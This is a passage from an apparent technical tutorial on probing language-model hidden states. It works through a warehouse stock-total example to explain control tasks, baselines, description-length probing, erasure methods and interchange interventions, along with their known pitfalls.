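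The remedy is to use the same weights at every step but let the constant b vary from step to step. If some episodes include losses, the average total falls over time. These constants alone will then predict some of the variation in the total, so the baseline should include them too.

A probe can transfer poorly even when the model's representation format has not changed. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for ordinary numerals had an R squared of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had 0.34 on ordinary numerals. Yet a single probe trained on both notations exceeded 0.998, so the two shared a direction that training on one notation had not been enough to find. A researcher should therefore train one probe on all steps before concluding that a model represents the total differently at different steps.

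### Whether to expect a total at all

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they might be expected to retain whatever helps with prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, make this idea precise for sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After symbol x, the new belief state is

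η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Their simplest example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins midway and sees 0, 1 knows that a random bit comes next. One who sees 1, 0 cannot tell where in the pattern they are, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely to come next. But if the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that discarded the difference between the two cases because it didn't affect the next symbol would be worse at predicting the symbol after that.

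Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. A linear map from the transformer's hidden states recovered them. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an R squared of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The map worked only when they combined the hidden states from all layers and failed on each layer alone, so probing one layer at a time would have missed the belief states.

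In a board game, the position determines which moves are possible, so the belief state corresponds to the board. For the warehouses, it corresponds to the three stock levels. A linear probe may recover the total from these levels, but the theory gives no reason to expect a separate representation of it. In the story where staff rearrange the stock overnight, however, only the total of the old levels helps much in predicting the morning count. That story is therefore a better place to look for a separate representation of the total than an ordinary run of transfers.

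This carries over to language models only in part. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. They acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it need not keep the total, or even the levels, in its latest hidden state. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear format, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

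A stricter hypothesis is that a network encodes a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. An informal 2026 experiment tested this on small transformers, with predictions published in a dated code repository before training. It used MLP probes and counted a feature as present if the probe scored more than 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

The first prediction was that the network would not encode the starting cell late in a path through a maze, because the next step depends on the current cell and the goal. But the difference was 0.152, and the hypothesis was then revised to exclude features that attention simply copies forward from the input. In logs of web requests, the revised hypothesis correctly predicted that the size of a session's first response would be decodable. It also predicted that a running count of large responses would be absent,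 but the difference there was 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position in the session. The probe also failed to find the distance in the maze, which the hypothesis predicted would be present.

These networks are small, and the starting cell was only faintly decodable, with a score of 0.20. The count may also have been useful, if sessions with many large responses tend to have more of them later. That would be evidence against the strict hypothesis but not against Shai and colleagues' argument, which covers the whole future. The result for the starting cell is the most relevant to a conserved total because the starting cell, like the opening stock, is fixed at the start and never changes. The network retained some information about it without needing it, so finding a constant in the hidden state is weak evidence that the constant is useful to the model.

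Since theory does not settle whether the total should be present, a negative result needs a positive control. One option is to add a question about the total to the end of each episode, keep the episodes that the model answers correctly, and fit the same kind of probe just before the answer. If the probe succeeds there with the same number of episodes and the same target format, but fails at every step before the question, then a lack of data or the wrong number format is less likely to explain the failure. If it fails in both places, the problem may lie in the probe's design, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model tracks the total.

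## Controls for success that does not come from the model's computation

A probe may recover the total in new warehouse episodes because of something other than the language model's computation. It may have memorised its labels, for example, or used a cue in the log that a simple word counter could also use. A control replaces one part of the experiment, keeps the rest fixed and measures how much of the probe's score remains.

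### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early network that computes a vector for each word in its context. For the control task, they kept the hidden states and the type of probe but replaced the labels. They gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

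Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe and an MLP with 1,000 intermediate units, the results were

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

MLP: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The MLP could memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo had computed parts of speech. Cutting the MLP's intermediate layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Linear probes also memorise a good deal, as their control score of 71.2 shows.

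Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. If so, the control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, since it reports that control accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights. Selectivity can therefore rise because a layer makes words harder to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also objects that a lookup table solves the control task perfectly for known words, but not real part-of-speech tagging, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

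For numerical targets, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, calculate selectivity by subtracting the control task's R squared from the real task's. Their control task gives a random value to each word or short sequence of words. In the warehouses, it is less clear what should receive the random values. If each episode receives another episode's total and the test episodes are new, no probe can predict the random totals, so selectivity is about equal to the real task's R squared. The control then detects leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't test whether the probe can memorise random labels, because that test requires the labelled items to recur in the test data, as words do.

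### A high score that came from a short list of colours

The control task can also detect when a probe's score comes from the labels alone. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming the usual colour of an object or the first letter of a word. The probes were small MLPs, and a probe's prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring answers.

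For objects outside the training data, the probes had the right colour in their top ten in 82 to 88 percent of cases. Nadaf then shuffled the colours among the objects and fitted identical probes to the same hidden states. These control probes scored 88 to 99 percent, and in all six models they did at least as well as the real ones. There are few common colours, so a probe that lists the same ten for every object will nearly always include the right one. For first letters, the real probe did much better than its control, scoring 91.2 percent against 34.6 percent in one version of Gemma-2-9B.

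Nadaf also steered the models with function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples, minus the average for prompts without examples. Adding it to the hidden state of a prompt without examples often made the model perform the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the model's output layer, applied to earlier hidden states, rarely ranked the answer in the top ten. The MLP probes decoded the answer in five of these ten cases. No decoder succeeded in the other five, although steering produced the right answer 46 to 90 percent of the time.

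This is weaker evidence than it seems that the answer could not be decoded. Three of the five cases involve object colour, where the control scores were so high that selectivity could be at most 12 points, and Nadaf required 5. The decoders were also run on hidden states without the function vector, so the models may have computed the answer only after the vector was added. But the result does show that an intervention can succeed where a probe fails.

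### Counting the bits

A probe's accuracy does not show how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits.

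They also need to agree on a probe. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. Before each later block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far.

Suppose 40 episodes each have one of four equally likely totals. Without a probe, sending each label takes 2 bits, or 80 bits in all. With the online code, the first ten labels take 20 bits. If a probe trained on those ten gives each of the next ten correct totals a probability of 0.5, they take 10 bits. If a probe trained on all 20 then gives each of the remaining correct totals a probability of 0.9, the last 20 labels take about 3 bits. The total is 33 bits. If the probe did no better than chance until it had trained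 on all 40 labels, the online code would save nothing, even if the final probe was accurate. Voita and Titov's other code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two codes gave similar results.

Measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, instead of accuracy reversed the comparison between real and random tags for ELMo's initial word vectors, which do not yet take context into account. The MLP probe was 96.3 percent accurate on the random tags and 93.7 percent on the real ones, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

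Measuring description length rules out the explanation that the probe reached its score by brute force, but not that it relied on a simple surface cue, which is easy to learn. For example, a probe that reads a copy of the opening total would get an excellent score. The blocks must contain whole episodes, as the training and test sets must.

### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the architecture, the inputs and the probing procedure, but replaces the learned weights with random ones. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. In this experiment, probes labelled parts of speech and also the types of phrases, such as noun phrases:

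| Hidden states | Accuracy, parts of speech | Bits, parts of speech | Accuracy, phrases | Bits, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 91.3% | 462,000 | 75.9% | 1,149,000 |
| With random layers | 95.7% | 294,000 | 77.6% | 1,081,000 |
| With trained layers | 97.8% | 192,000 | 86.4% | 570,000 |

For parts of speech, random layers gave two thirds of the trained network's gain in accuracy over word vectors, presumably because even random mixing gives the probe information about neighbouring words. They helped much less with phrases. Comparing the trained network only with the word vectors would have made all of these gains look like results of training.

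If a probe does much better on the trained network than on an untrained one, random mixing of the input cannot fully explain its success. But the trained network may have learned only to copy. With random weights, attention spreads over much of the warehouse log, so little of the opening total may reach the last token in a form the probe can read. A trained network can copy that total to the last token unchanged. The probe would then score much higher on the trained network even though the network had calculated nothing.

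### Cues that random labels miss

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the input and the label, including the link through a surface cue. A probe that relies on the cue will therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, as will a probe that decodes an answer the model computed.

*How High Is 0.6?* re-examines published probes that classified simulated users' age groups from Llama-2-Chat's hidden states with 98 percent accuracy. A probe trained on shuffled ages could do no better than chance, 25 percent, on new conversations, so the selectivity would be 73 points. But a classifier that only counted words and short letter sequences in the conversations also reached 98 percent. The conversations were written to reveal the users' ages, so the probes' accuracy cannot establish that the model represents a user's age, although it may.

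A text-only classifier tests whether such cues are enough to predict the labels. It uses the same examples, labels and split as the probe, but its input is simple features of the text instead of the hidden state. The most extreme version is a position-only classifier, which receives only the step number. These controls can rule out only the explanations that their features cover, so the probe may still be using a cue that they miss.

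*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends using both random labels and the strongest available surface classifier as controls. Braun studied whether probes can detect that a model saw certain test questions during training. The seen and unseen questions often come from different periods, so a classifier can separate them by topic alone. Braun's surface classifier uses letter sequences, text length, averaged token vectors and the probabilities another model assigns to the text.

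But adding features can make a baseline worse. In Braun's simulations, where the model had no memory of the questions, increasing the number of baseline features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the baseline's accuracy from 65 to 57 percent, because the larger baseline had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. Subtracting the larger baseline made the probe falsely appear to have found something in 99 percent of simulations, compared with 3 percent for the smaller one. A baseline that fits many features poorly is therefore a bad control, even if the features contain the cue.

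A text baseline can also be too strong. A program that reads the log and carries out every transfer will predict the total perfectly, so no probe can beat it. Researchers therefore have to state what the baseline is not allowed to compute.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* turns this choice into a scale. Let T be the target, I the model's full input and O a restricted description of that input. The floor is the best R squared that any predictor could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from I:

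floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe's R squared − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can disappear in two ways. If the warehouse episodes contain only transfers and O includes the opening total, the floor rises to 1, the same as the ceiling, so an R squared of 0.95 is below the floor. If the episodes include losses but the log records only that "some stock spoiled", the ceiling falls towards the floor, because even a perfect reader couldn't work out the total.

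For Othello, the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. The paper uses accuracy instead of R squared and builds three floors for disc colour. The first uses the move number and the square's location, and reaches 0.62. The second adds whether the square was one of the last four moves and who played there, and reaches 0.66. The third adds who played on the square at any point and how long ago, and reaches 0.80. This third floor describes the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped, so the gap between 0.80 and 1 is due to flips. A similar floor for ownership (the "mine" and "yours" labels) reaches 0.81.

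| Target and probe | Floor without flips | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, linear | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% |
| Colour, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.892 | 45% |
| Ownership, linear | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% |

The linear probe for ownership gains 0.176 out of a possible 0.19 (92 percent, calculated from unrounded figures). The linear probe for colour does worse than a baseline that ignores every flip. That baseline used decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, but a linear version still scored 0.762. So the ownership probe is evidence that the network computes flips, but the colour probe is not, even though its accuracy is far above the 0.46 expected by chance. The figure for the nonlinear probes is probably too low, because they had only about 4,700 training positions per square and the original nonlinear probes did much better.

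The paper also gives baselines for published probes of facts about the world. Predicting the coordinates of places around the world from the spelling of their names alone gives an R squared of 0.61, while probes on two sizes of Llama-2 reached 0.88 and 0.91. For places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33, and the probes reached only 0.22 and 0.36. The New York probe scores could therefore come from either a map of the city in the model or cues such as borough names.

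Researchers can also rule out a cue by testing the probe on data where the cue no longer works. A classifier that uses only word counts identifies true statements of the form "x is larger than y" with 99 percent accuracy. When it is trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy falls to 49 percent, while the published probes stay at 97 percent. A probe for the warehouse total could be trained on logs with one wording and tested on logs with another.

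The share of headroom comes out too high when the floor is too low, and researchers can estimate the floor only with the features and classifiers they think to try. The ceiling is also unknown for most facts about the world, so the paper sets it to 1. When the headroom is small, tiny differences in raw scores produce extreme shares. The shares for the probes of user attributes ranged from −117 to 27 percent, and the paper advises comparing raw scores in such cases.

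### What the hidden state adds

Comparing a probe with a separate baseline can also be unfair to the hidden state, which may lack something the baseline has and contain something the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline to both probes. If B is the vector of baseline features and h is the hidden state, they calculate

score of a probe on [B; h] − score of a probe on [B; 0],

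where the brackets join two vectors and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of h.

Suppose the opening total has a variance of 16 across episodes and an independent loss has a variance of 4, so the current total has a variance of 20. The baseline uses only the opening total, and the hidden state contains only the loss. The baseline alone predicts the current total with an R squared of 0.8, and the hidden state alone with 0.2, so subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's gives −0.6. Together they predict the current total perfectly, so conditional probing gives a gain of 0.2 over the baseline.

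In ELMo, plain subtraction had suggested that the second layer contained clearly less information about parts of speech than the first. Conditioning on the word vectors reduced the gap from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. In RoBERTa, a later transformer, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the upper layers, but most of what faded was already available from the word vectors. The information added by context persisted much deeper into the network. Conditional probing agrees with the headroom analysis for Othello. Adding the hidden state to the baseline without flips lowers linear accuracy by 0.001 for colour and raises it by 0.180 for ownership.

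The conditional gain still depends on the headroom, which is the most a probe could gain. *How High Is 0.6?* shows this with a transformer that combines the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ. When the test data became noisier, the conditional gain for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom for linear probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the network recovered 95 percent of it both times, so the lower gain is not evidence that the network stopped representing the precision.

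A conditional gain also doesn't show that the hidden state contains the target. In the warehouse example, the hidden state contained only the loss, and the joint probe did the subtraction. If the hidden state had contained the current total instead, the gain would have been the same 0.2. To tell these cases apart, the researcher should also report the score of a probe trained on the hidden state alone, which would be 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Adding the size of the loss to the baseline would reduce the gain to zero in both cases.

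### Baselines for a conserved total

A probe for a total needs to be compared with baselines that are given the starting value, the last printed number, the step index and the number of events of each kind. The starting value matters most, as a modified version of the warehouse task shows. In this version, each of the three warehouses opens with 12 units on average, and the opening levels are independent, each with a variance of 16. Transfers then change B's level by an amount with a mean of zero and a variance of 16. In half of the episodes, damp ruins half of B's stock at the end. The final total has a variance of 53. The table below shows how well the best possible baselines perform, and its middle column gives each baseline's prediction for the earlier episode, which opened with 12, 7 and 5 units and moved 3 from A to B before the damp.

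| What the baseline knows | Predicted total | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Opening total | 22 | 0.76 |
| Opening total, and whether damp struck | 20 | 0.94 |
| Opening levels, and whether damp struck | 20.5 | 0.96 |
| The full log | 19 | 1 |

The third baseline ignores transfers, much as the Othello baseline ignores flips. Its R squared is above 0.95, so a probe could reach 0.95 from a hidden state that reflected none of the transfers.

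The step index can help predict the total when one probe covers all steps of episodes with losses, because the average total falls over time. Event counts can also help, even when the log doesn't print the size of a loss, because each loss lowers the total by a typical amount. The numbers of deliveries and losses can therefore give a good estimate of the total without any record of the stock levels.

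If the environment prints a stock count every ten steps, copying the latest count gives the right total until the next loss or delivery. Researchers should therefore score the probe separately on steps where the total has changed since the last count. The baseline should also include the most recent number of any kind, since the size of the latest transfer may correlate with the total stock.

Researchers can also design episodes that leave a probe more room to beat the baseline that ignores transfers. If every test episode opens with 12, 7 and 5 units and damp always strikes halfway through, the totals differ only because of the transfers made before the damp, so this baseline has an R squared of zero.

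Another useful baseline is the net number of units moved into B over the whole episode. A linear probe could compute this sum itself if the hidden state contained a trace of each transfer. But transfers after the damp don't affect the total, so this sum is often misleading. To beat this baseline, a probe needs information about how much stock B held when the damp struck.

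## Changing the hidden state to test whether the model uses what was decoded

A probe can beat every baseline and still decode a total that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the total, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and check whether the output changes the way it should if the total were different.

In the story where staff rearrange stock overnight, the total is 24 units and the morning count finds 10 in A and 8 in B, which leaves 6 for C. Suppose a linear probe decodes the total at the last token of the evening log, before the model reads any of the morning's numbers. If the model uses that total, changing it to 30 in the hidden state should make the model predict 12 units in C. Asking the model for the total would be a weaker test, because an edit that only made the token "30" more likely would pass it.

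Suppose the hidden state has only three entries, h = (4, 3, 7), and the probe has weights w = (3, 4, 0) and no constant term. The probe's output is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24.

### Adding a vector

The simplest intervention, often called steering, replaces h with h + αw, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. This raises the reading by α(w·w), which is 25α here. Setting α to 0.24 raises the reading from 24 to 30 and changes the hidden state to (4.72, 3.96, 7). The model uses the total if it predicts 12 units in C when the reading is set to 30, 9 when it is set to 27, and 3 when it is set to 21. Answers that follow the edit in this way, as Othello-GPT's did, are much better evidence than answers that merely change.

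An answer of 12 still doesn't show that the total has a representation of its own. If three linear probes with weights a, b and c decode the stock levels, then w = a + b + c. When a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, adding 6 to the total also adds 2 to each level, so a model that adds up the three levels in the morning would also answer 12. No edit δ can change the reading of the total while leaving all three levels alone, because if a·δ = b·δ = c·δ = 0, then w·δ is also 0 and the reading stays at 24. To separate the total from the levels, the researcher needs a layer where only the total is decodable, or a direction chosen by its effect on the model's answers.

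### Erasing the property

If the model uses the total, removing it should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fit a linear probe, delete the directions it responds to, and repeat with a new probe until none does better than guessing the most common class. Deleting one direction v of length 1 means computing

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

They tested this on the final hidden states of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. Before any deletion, BERT identified 94 percent of the words when they were visible in the input. The last two columns give its accuracy after deletion.

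| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The result for parts of speech is good evidence of use, because deleting random directions did much less damage. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but this is less convincing because BERT's hidden states have only 768 entries, and deleting 738 random directions destroys nearly everything too. When the researchers gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so deleting the relations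 must have removed other information as well.

Phrase starts were easy to decode, but deleting them did little harm. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the task it was trained for, deleting phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions. One explanation is that earlier layers had already used the phrase starts.

A gentler method appears in *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest linear edit that leaves no linear classifier better than a constant guess:

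h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state. W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, P keeps only the part that varies with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the formula removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property. Elazar and colleagues deleted 36 directions for phrase starts.

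For a number and an ordinary least-squares probe, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − (w·h − w·μ)g,

where g is the average change in the hidden state that accompanies a one-unit rise in the reading. If the average reading is 20 and g = (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), erasing the total from the toy hidden state subtracts 4g and leaves (3.2, 2.6, 5.8), which reads 20. The third entry changes even though the probe gives it no weight, because it also varies with the total. After this edit every episode reads 20. A model that uses the total in this form should therefore expect about 2 units in C, whatever the evening log contained. If it stops producing sensible numbers altogether, the edit has damaged something else.

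Accuracy can also drop because erasing the total removes information that correlates with it. For example, warehouse A tends to be full when the total is large, so erasing the total also removes some information about the level in A. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines a variant called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the hidden state and a chosen label. SPLINCE could preserve this covariance for the level in A, but not for all three levels at once, because the three covariances add up to the total's, which erasure must reduce to zero.

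When accuracy doesn't drop, the total may remain in the hidden state in a nonlinear form. Suppose one entry of the hidden state equals the total in a random half of the episodes and minus the total in the other half. The entry's covariance with the total is zero, so *LEACE* doesn't change it, but an MLP can recover the total from the entry's absolute value. *LEACE*'s guarantee also covers only average loss, not ranking. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear score can still have an AUC different from 0.5 after the averages of the two groups have become equal.

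### Exchanging hidden states between inputs

An interchange takes the new value from a second input, the donor. The researcher can replace the whole hidden state or only the part along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h)v.

Suppose a donor episode has a total of 30 and the hidden state (6, 3, 1). Along the probe's direction, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the donor's value is 6 and the original value is 4.8. Exchanging only this value adds 1.2v to the original state and gives (4.72, 3.96, 7), the same hidden state that steering produced. Exchanging the whole state gives (6, 3, 1), which also copies whatever the third entry represents.

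Both exchanges should make the model predict 12 units in C, since only the sum of the old stock levels matters in the morning. The donor's hidden state is taken before the donor's morning count, so it can't contain the donor's answer. An exchange at the last token before the answer would be harder to interpret, because it could simply copy the donor's answer across.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction v by gradient descent, running many exchanges and adjusting v until the outputs match those the hypothesis predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which they match. DAS could search for a direction that changes the expected stock in C without changing the model's answers about the evening levels. A probe cannot supply such a direction when all three levels are decodable.

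### Controls for interventions

Each control changes something about the edit that should make no difference, or checks an output that should stay the same.

| Edit at the end of the evening log | Expected stock in C if the model uses the total |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Value from a donor with a total of 30 | 12 |
| Value from a donor with a total of 24 but different levels | 6 |
| Random direction, same length as the edit to 30 | 6 |
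| Total erased, with an average reading of 20 | 2 |

Editing the hidden state along a random direction is a necessary control, but a weak one. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the probe's direction, so an edit of the same length changes the probe's reading by about 0.1 units instead of 6. Hidden states may also vary little along the random direction, and later layers may make little use of it. A stricter control uses the direction of a probe fitted to another property, such as the product's name, or to shuffled totals.

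Using a donor input with the same total tests whether the exchange transfers anything besides the total. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) included such donors in its search for directions, rewarding those that preserved the answer when both inputs had the same value. Another useful test is to ask the model about things the edit should not change, such as the product's name. RAVEL, a benchmark for locating facts in language models, scores methods partly on whether other attributes stay unchanged. Exchanging the whole hidden state usually fails such a test because it replaces the other attributes too.

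### Waking a dormant pathway

An exchange can produce exactly the right output through a direction that normally carries no information to the output. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer and output are

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The entry h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. The output depends on x only through h₃.

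Let the original input be 24 and the donor 30, and exchange the part along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂. The two hidden states differ by 6/√2 along v, so the edit adds 3 to each of these entries. The hidden state changes from (24, 0, 24) to (27, 3, 24), and the output is

0·27 + 2·3 + 1·24 = 30.

The exchange passes the test perfectly even though it doesn't change h₃. The difference in h₁ activates h₂, which makes up for the unchanged value in h₃. Exchanging only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 24.

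They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name Mary. Exchanging information about which name came first should make it prefer John. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the two names' scores each exchange removed. Above 100 percent, the model prefers the other name on average.

| What the exchange replaced | Inside an MLP | Residual stream |
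|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Exchanging all of the MLP's activations even helped the original answer slightly. In the residual stream, removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads made little difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update at a token's position passes through it, whereas information can bypass a single MLP.

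Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the diagnostic also rejects good directions. In the copying network, h₃ itself has a component that the output weights ignore. When they remove this component, the exchange keeps only a fifth of its effect, so the output rises from 24 to 25.2 instead of 30. That result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full effect for h₃, but also for the misleading direction. Either way, the diagnostic cannot identify the faithful direction in this network.

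They also think the MLP experiment found nothing, because the exchange changed which name the model preferred in only about 4 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They point out that a circuit often has several contributing parts, and that three parts that each removed half of the gap would together change the answer. Their experiment does show that the direction's effect is not one the MLP normally has. It casts less doubt on probes on hidden states, because those probes read the residual stream.

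Related problems can still occur with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more flexible linear map than DAS to link two unrelated directions in the residual stream, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

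Their other example is harder to recognise as spurious. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so the model has to carry a 1, while 18 + 11 needs no carry. Replacing the carry information in 27 + 64 with that from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a learned map achieved this kind of change in Llama-3.1-8B. But the model hardly needs the two dimensions the map used, since erasing them lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. Sutter and colleagues suggest that steering with probes could go wrong in the same way. For example, a direction that separates large totals from small ones could become linked to one that raises any predicted number by 6.

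### When part of a hidden state does more than the whole

Replacing a hidden state only along a learned direction can change the output more than replacing the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give an example in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Suppose input B's hidden state equals input A's plus (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit added to either entry. Replacing A's whole state with B's raises the output by 1. Replacing only the part along (0.924, 0.383) adds about (0.854, 0.354) to A's state and raises the output by 1.207. The part along the perpendicular direction accounts for the remaining −0.207. The partial replacement has a larger effect because it also changes the second entry, which is the same for both inputs.

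When a small change to the hidden state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts on the output add up to the effect of the whole change. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, so a larger effect does not mean that the part isolates the property better. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so training tends to select such parts.

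Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of distributed alignment search (DAS) in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last hidden state before the output, exchanging the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS typically produced 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, its effect was typically within 3 percent of that target, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

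The excess also appeared deeper inside six smaller models, where DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state exchange at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one movie review, exchanging the whole hidden state at the verb "cherished" moved the answer 9 percent as far as changing the review did, while exchanging the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed almost all of the learned direction's effect. The direction worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to the verb, which the whole-state exchange hardly changed.

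A probe is less prone to this problem because it is fitted to the hidden states, not the outputs. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected an error in the code of CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods, the probes' effects on the affected tasks rose to nearly the level of whole-state exchange, while the effects of DAS were still larger than that. In the warehouse example, exchanging the whole state should also make the model predict 12 units in C. If the exchange raises the prediction only to 7, while a change along a learned direction raises it to 12, most of the change comes from the search for that direction.

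### What a powerful enough map can prove

Researchers often use interchange experiments to support the broader claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, the researcher looks for a reversible map φ that turns the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with the donor's and maps the result back with φ⁻¹. If the network's outputs always match the algorithm's after the same replacements, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

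Without limits on φ, this test is empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable
- different inputs give different hidden states at every layer
- some hidden state at every layer leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps
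- the network solves the task

If every input has a distinct hidden state, φ can assign coordinates to each state almost like a lookup table, and there is always some hidden state that gives the required output. Unrestricted probes have a similar problem.

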